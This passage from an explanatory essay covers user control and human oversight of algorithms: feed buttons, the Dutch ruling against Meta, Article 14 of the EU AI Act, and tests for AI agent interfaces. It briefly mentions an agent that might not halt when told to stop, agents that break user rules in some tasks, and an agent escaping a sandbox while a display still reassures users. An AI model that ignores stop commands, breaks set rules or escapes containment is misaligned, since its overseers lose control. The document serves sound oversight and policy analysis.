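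Only 28% of the people who had the random slider used it. For those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. People who used the working slider showed a similar small increase, so asking users whether they feel in control would not have revealed which slider worked.

Other research also suggests that people are harder to fool than the 2018 result implied. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Some of them probably involved choices that made no difference to the outcome, like picking between lottery tickets with the same odds. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it improved their chances.

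People may accept a system more readily if they have even a little control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people to forecast students' test scores accurately and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. More people chose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and how much they could adjust them made little difference. Some participants could move each forecast by at most two percentile points. If the algorithm put a student at 70 and the participant thought 50 was right, they could lower the forecast only to 68.

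The participants benefited, because the algorithm was generally better at forecasting than they were and the adjustment persuaded them to use it. They were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe the algorithm was superior. But a bank could use the same effect to get its employees to accept a biased loan score. So people's acceptance of a system is weak evidence of how much they can correct it.

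### Feedback buttons on YouTube and TikTok

In the 2018 study, existing settings had little effect on how satisfied people were with their own feeds. Users often tried to control their feeds without the settings, for example by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

Mozilla's 2022 study *Does this button work?* tested whether YouTube's buttons worked any better. Its 22,722 volunteers installed a tool that recorded their recommendations. When a volunteer rejected a video, the tool sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for comparison, none. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

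The figures depend on what the researchers counted as unwanted. Someone who blocks a channel may be tired of its presenter but still interested in the subject, so recommending a similar video from another channel isn't necessarily a failure. That reasoning applies less to "Not interested", which people could reasonably expect to affect similar videos. Many of the people Mozilla surveyed had resorted to trial and error, and one complained that what they rejected always came back eventually. The study is now four years old, and YouTube may have changed how the buttons work.

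TikTok's equivalent, "Not Interested", worked much better in a recent audit. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied one account's viewing history onto several others, so they could compare what happened when each copy responded differently to the same kind of video. In their first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for an account that kept watching them. Skipping them reduced the share to 16%, and marking them "Not Interested" reduced it to 4.75%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account with no history.

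Kaplan and colleagues then repeated the comparison 15 times with cooking, fitness and sports betting. Skipping videos and using the button both made the topic appear less often, and the button worked significantly better in ten of the runs. But TikTok still hides the button where Ibrahim and colleagues found it. The audit shows that users who overlook it are missing a control that can work, though it doesn't show how many people do.

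The researchers also tested whether the effect lasted by having some accounts go back to watching the rejected topic after 200 videos. The topic returned significantly in five of 15 runs for accounts that had used the button, compared with 11 for accounts that had only skipped videos. The button's effect had not expired on its own, since these accounts had started watching the topic again, and a person who does that may have changed their mind. But someone trying to give up gambling might watch one betting video in a weak moment and want their earlier request to count for more than that video, and the button gives them no way to indicate this.

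Automated accounts are more persistent than people. They responded to every video the software had classified as on topic and had no other interests to fill the feed. A person who uses the button twice and gives up could see almost no change.

### Choosing manual approval in Claude Code

The same three conditions can show what a person gains by changing a setting in an AI product. For example, Claude Code users can still choose manual approval instead of auto mode. The choice lasts, since Anthropic kept it in place when changing the default, and users can tell manual approval is on because permission prompts appear.

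Manual approval works as intended for users who want to steer the agent by refusing a command and explaining why, but it may not protect those who want to block dangerous commands. A user who reads no more carefully than the testers in Anthropic's experiment would probably be less safe with manual approval than with the classifier, even if they felt more in charge. They are also unlikely to discover this through use, because responding to harmless prompts doesn't show whether they would catch a dangerous one.

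The setting gives the first user real control but may give the second only the appearance of control. To describe such a setting honestly, a company has to explain what it is useful for as well as what it does.

### The Dutch ruling on feeds that reset themselves

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't use *profiling*, meaning predictions based on data about the user. Meta offered one on Facebook and Instagram, but the apps went back to the profiled feed when users closed and reopened them or moved between some sections. The alternative feed also lacked some of the usual functions.

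Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court shortly before the national election of October 2025. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the District Court of Amsterdam reasoned that choosing the feed without profiling is a deliberate action, which users don't deliberately undo by moving to another section. In the court's view, making people choose again every time "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy". *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) explains that the court also found that requiring this repeated choice broke the Act's ban on *dark patterns*, designs that deceive users or interfere with their free choices.

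*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (Court of Appeal Amsterdam, 2026) sets out the two orders from that ruling. Meta had to keep a user's choice when they changed sections or reopened the app, and it had to make the option directly and easily accessible on the main pages where it had been hard to find. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should apply only until the election, which was weeks away. As Fabbri points out, if the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to comply. The appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of December, and Meta made the changes on January 6. Dutch users got a lasting choice more than two months after the election that had made the case urgent. About 4% of them still didn't have it in mid-March, which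 Meta attributed to bugs.

In March 2026 the appeal court upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty. Meta told Reuters that it was confident it complied with the Act and would contest the ruling in full proceedings (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*). It has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will decide whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

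The orders cover only users in the Netherlands, although the rule behind them applies across the EU. The Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that the judge had interpreted existing European rules rather than setting a stricter national one. Courts elsewhere could read the rules the same way, but the European Commission, which is mainly responsible for enforcing them against the largest platforms, has not said how it interprets them.

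Fabbri also wonders whether people will use the control once they have it. If they behave like the participants in Hsu and colleagues' main experiment, most won't. But low use isn't a good reason to let the choice reset. It may be partly due to the effort of choosing again every day, and each reset takes the feed away from people who do want a different one, however few they are.

### What Article 14 requires of an interface

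The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Social media feeds and coding agents are not normally in this class. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A system that people can examine only after it has finished would not meet this requirement.

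Article 14's purpose, given in its second paragraph, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the company could reasonably have foreseen. This is narrower than helping people get what they want. The article addresses the harm when a hiring program wrongly rejects disabled applicants, but not the dullness of job advertisements a program writes.

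Under the third paragraph, the strength of the measures depends on the risks, how autonomously the system works, and where people use it. The system's maker can build the measures in or specify measures for its customer to carry out. For example, the maker of loan-scoring software could design it to hold every refusal for review, or instruct the bank to arrange the reviews.

The fourth paragraph sets out what the person overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column gives invented examples for a bank employee who oversees a loan-scoring program.

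| Point | What the person must be able to do | What the employee's screen could provide |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | A warning that the program learned from few self-employed applicants |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | A request for the employee's own opinion before it shows the score |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | A note of how many past borrowers with this score failed to repay |
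| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button to approve a loan despite the score, and a way to reopen a refusal |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button that leaves undecided applications waiting instead of refusing them |

The fifth paragraph covers systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

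Designers can turn points (d) and (e) into controls fairly directly. The phrase "safe state" is useful because stopping a program at the wrong moment can do damage, as with the half-replaced customer list. Point (b) gives designers much less guidance. A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" arguably makes people aware of the danger, but they may soon stop reading it. Asking for the employee's opinion first would probably do more, but it would add time to every application.

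Article 14 also doesn't require a correction to carry over to later decisions. An employee may override the score for one self-employed applicant and then find the same mistake in the next applicant's score. The override controls a single decision but hardly affects the program.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for "effectively". Before the EU had finished the law, Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues complained in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) that it left such terms underdefined, partly because researchers still lack good theories of how people and AI systems interact. For example, the Act requires companies to provide information about a system's accuracy and limits, but it doesn't specify how much detail. But Calero Valdez and colleagues warn that a large amount of information can persuade people to approve a result without checking it.

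Most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but a law that took effect in July delayed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Until those dates, no authority can use Article 14 to make a company show that its oversight works.

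### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks laws like this can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms well, although the evidence suggests people can't. People often follow an algorithm's bad advice, and when they overrule it, they may replace good advice with their own mistakes.

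His second objection follows from this. Suppose a welfare office wants to use a program that flags benefit claims as fraudulent, and critics object that it is often wrong. The office may get the program approved by promising that an official will review every flag. But if the official accepts nearly every flag, families still lose their benefits by mistake. The office can then blame the official, and the company that sold the program can point out that a human made the final decision. Without the promise, the office might have had to fix the program or give it up.

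An inspector who only counted reviews would miss this problem, just as the 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't show how many people read the prompts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's experiment suggests the problem could also arise when officials can make small changes to a program's results, because they may come to think better of the program even if the changes correct very little.

Article 14 requires *effective* oversight and mentions over-reliance, so a fair reading is that a company can't comply by putting an inattentive official in front of a screen. But this reading is useful only if somebody measures effectiveness. Article 14 requires companies to enable a person to notice and override errors, and a separate article requires customers to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies what share of errors these people must catch.

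Calero Valdez and colleagues offer a more constructive reply, although they weren't writing about Green. They argue that much of what researchers have learned from decades of studying people working with automation also applies to AI. Designers could use it to choose how much to automate, and to test whether people perceive, understand and can predict what a system does. But much of that research, including Bainbridge's and Endsley's, describes why oversight fails. It gives regulators good reasons to demand these tests but less confidence that products will pass them.

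Green proposes putting the burden of proof on agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification. An official could still be part of the system, but the agency couldn't use the official's presence as a substitute for evidence. A defender of oversight could say that a weak check is better than none, since an official who catches one mistake in seven still spares some families. That is a good argument against removing people from these decisions, but Green doesn't propose removing them.

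His objection is much weaker against rules like the Dutch order, because that order doesn't depend on a person catching rare errors under pressure. It requires the app to keep a setting, and anyone with a phone can check whether it has.

### Interface rules for agents

A regulator could write similarly specific rules for agents. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 systems and identifies six interface patterns that regulators might require. It compares such requirements to laws that make senders put an unsubscribe link in marketing emails. The link is a small part of the interface, but the sender has to build a system that removes people from the list. In the same way, a rule that users must be able to edit an agent's memory would force developers to store that memory in a form people can edit.

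In *watch mode*, an agent working on a sensitive site, such as a bank's, requires the user to supervise it directly and collects less information than usual. A *sandbox* is a closed-off part of a computer that keeps an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Feng and colleagues want users to see that the agent is in a sandbox and whether the sandbox is still intact.

They recommend that evaluators check whether developers have implemented the patterns and whether the patterns behave as expected, but don't specify how. Evaluators could use the following tests.

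| Pattern | A test a regulator could run | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | Compare the displayed actions with the system's own records | Whether the displayed reasoning is faithful |
| Interrupting the agent and taking over | Stop it in mid-task and count what it does afterwards | Whether users notice a problem in time |
| Watch mode | Send it to a test bank account and see whether it waits for supervision | Whether the person watching is paying attention |
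| Rules set by the user | Set a rule, then give the agent many tasks that tempt it to break the rule | Rare violations and ambiguous rules |
| Memory that users can inspect and edit | Delete a fact and see whether later answers still use it | Other conclusions the agent drew from the fact |
| A sandbox with a display of its condition | Open a leak on purpose and see whether the display changes | Leaks that nobody knows how to detect |

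Interruption is the easiest to check, because an action after the stop command is a clear failure. Testers should try the words frightened people type as well as the official command. OpenClaw would have passed a test that used only "stop", even though "STOP OPENCLAW" might not halt it.

Memory is also a good candidate for testing. A tester can tell an agent that they are vegetarian, delete this from its memory, and ask for dinner suggestions in a new conversation. Feng and colleagues worry that developers could discourage people from editing memory by putting the option deep in a settings menu, and suggest that rules could address the number of clicks needed to reach it, which an inspector can count quickly.

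Rules set by the user are harder to check because an agent may obey a rule many times before breaking it. An agent that breaks a rule in 3% of tasks still has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of obeying it in all 100 test tasks. Passing all 100 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate of violations is below about 3%, and it could still be close to that. For a rule against deleting customer records, 3% is far too high. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 tasks without a violation. If the software enforces the rule instead of relying on the model to follow it, an inspector can also examine the code.

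Green's objection also applies to watch mode and visible reasoning. A regulator can confirm that an agent waits for someone to watch, but Feng and colleagues admit that the person may be complacent or distracted. They compare this to Tesla drivers who keep their hands on the wheel, as the car requires, but stop paying attention.

Feng and colleagues would have regulators start with the patterns that developers have the least reason to provide voluntarily. Many products already show an agent's reasoning because customers like it, but few report the condition of the sandbox. Sandbox displays are also among the hardest patterns to regulate well, because researchers haven't settled what to measure. A display based on a poor measure could reassure people even after the agent had escaped. A regulator could sensibly begin with stop controls and editable memory, and fund research on sandboxes before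 requiring a display.

Any such test applies only to the version the regulator tested. Feng and colleagues expect that developers might remove useful patterns for convenience, because of market pressure, or after experiments on their users. The file names in Claude Code disappeared in an ordinary update. Regulators would therefore have to keep testing products after approving them. Checking even a single setting can take a long time. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026), Bits of Freedom writes that it had never used Meta's platforms as much as in the preceding months, just to find out whether the company was obeying the court.
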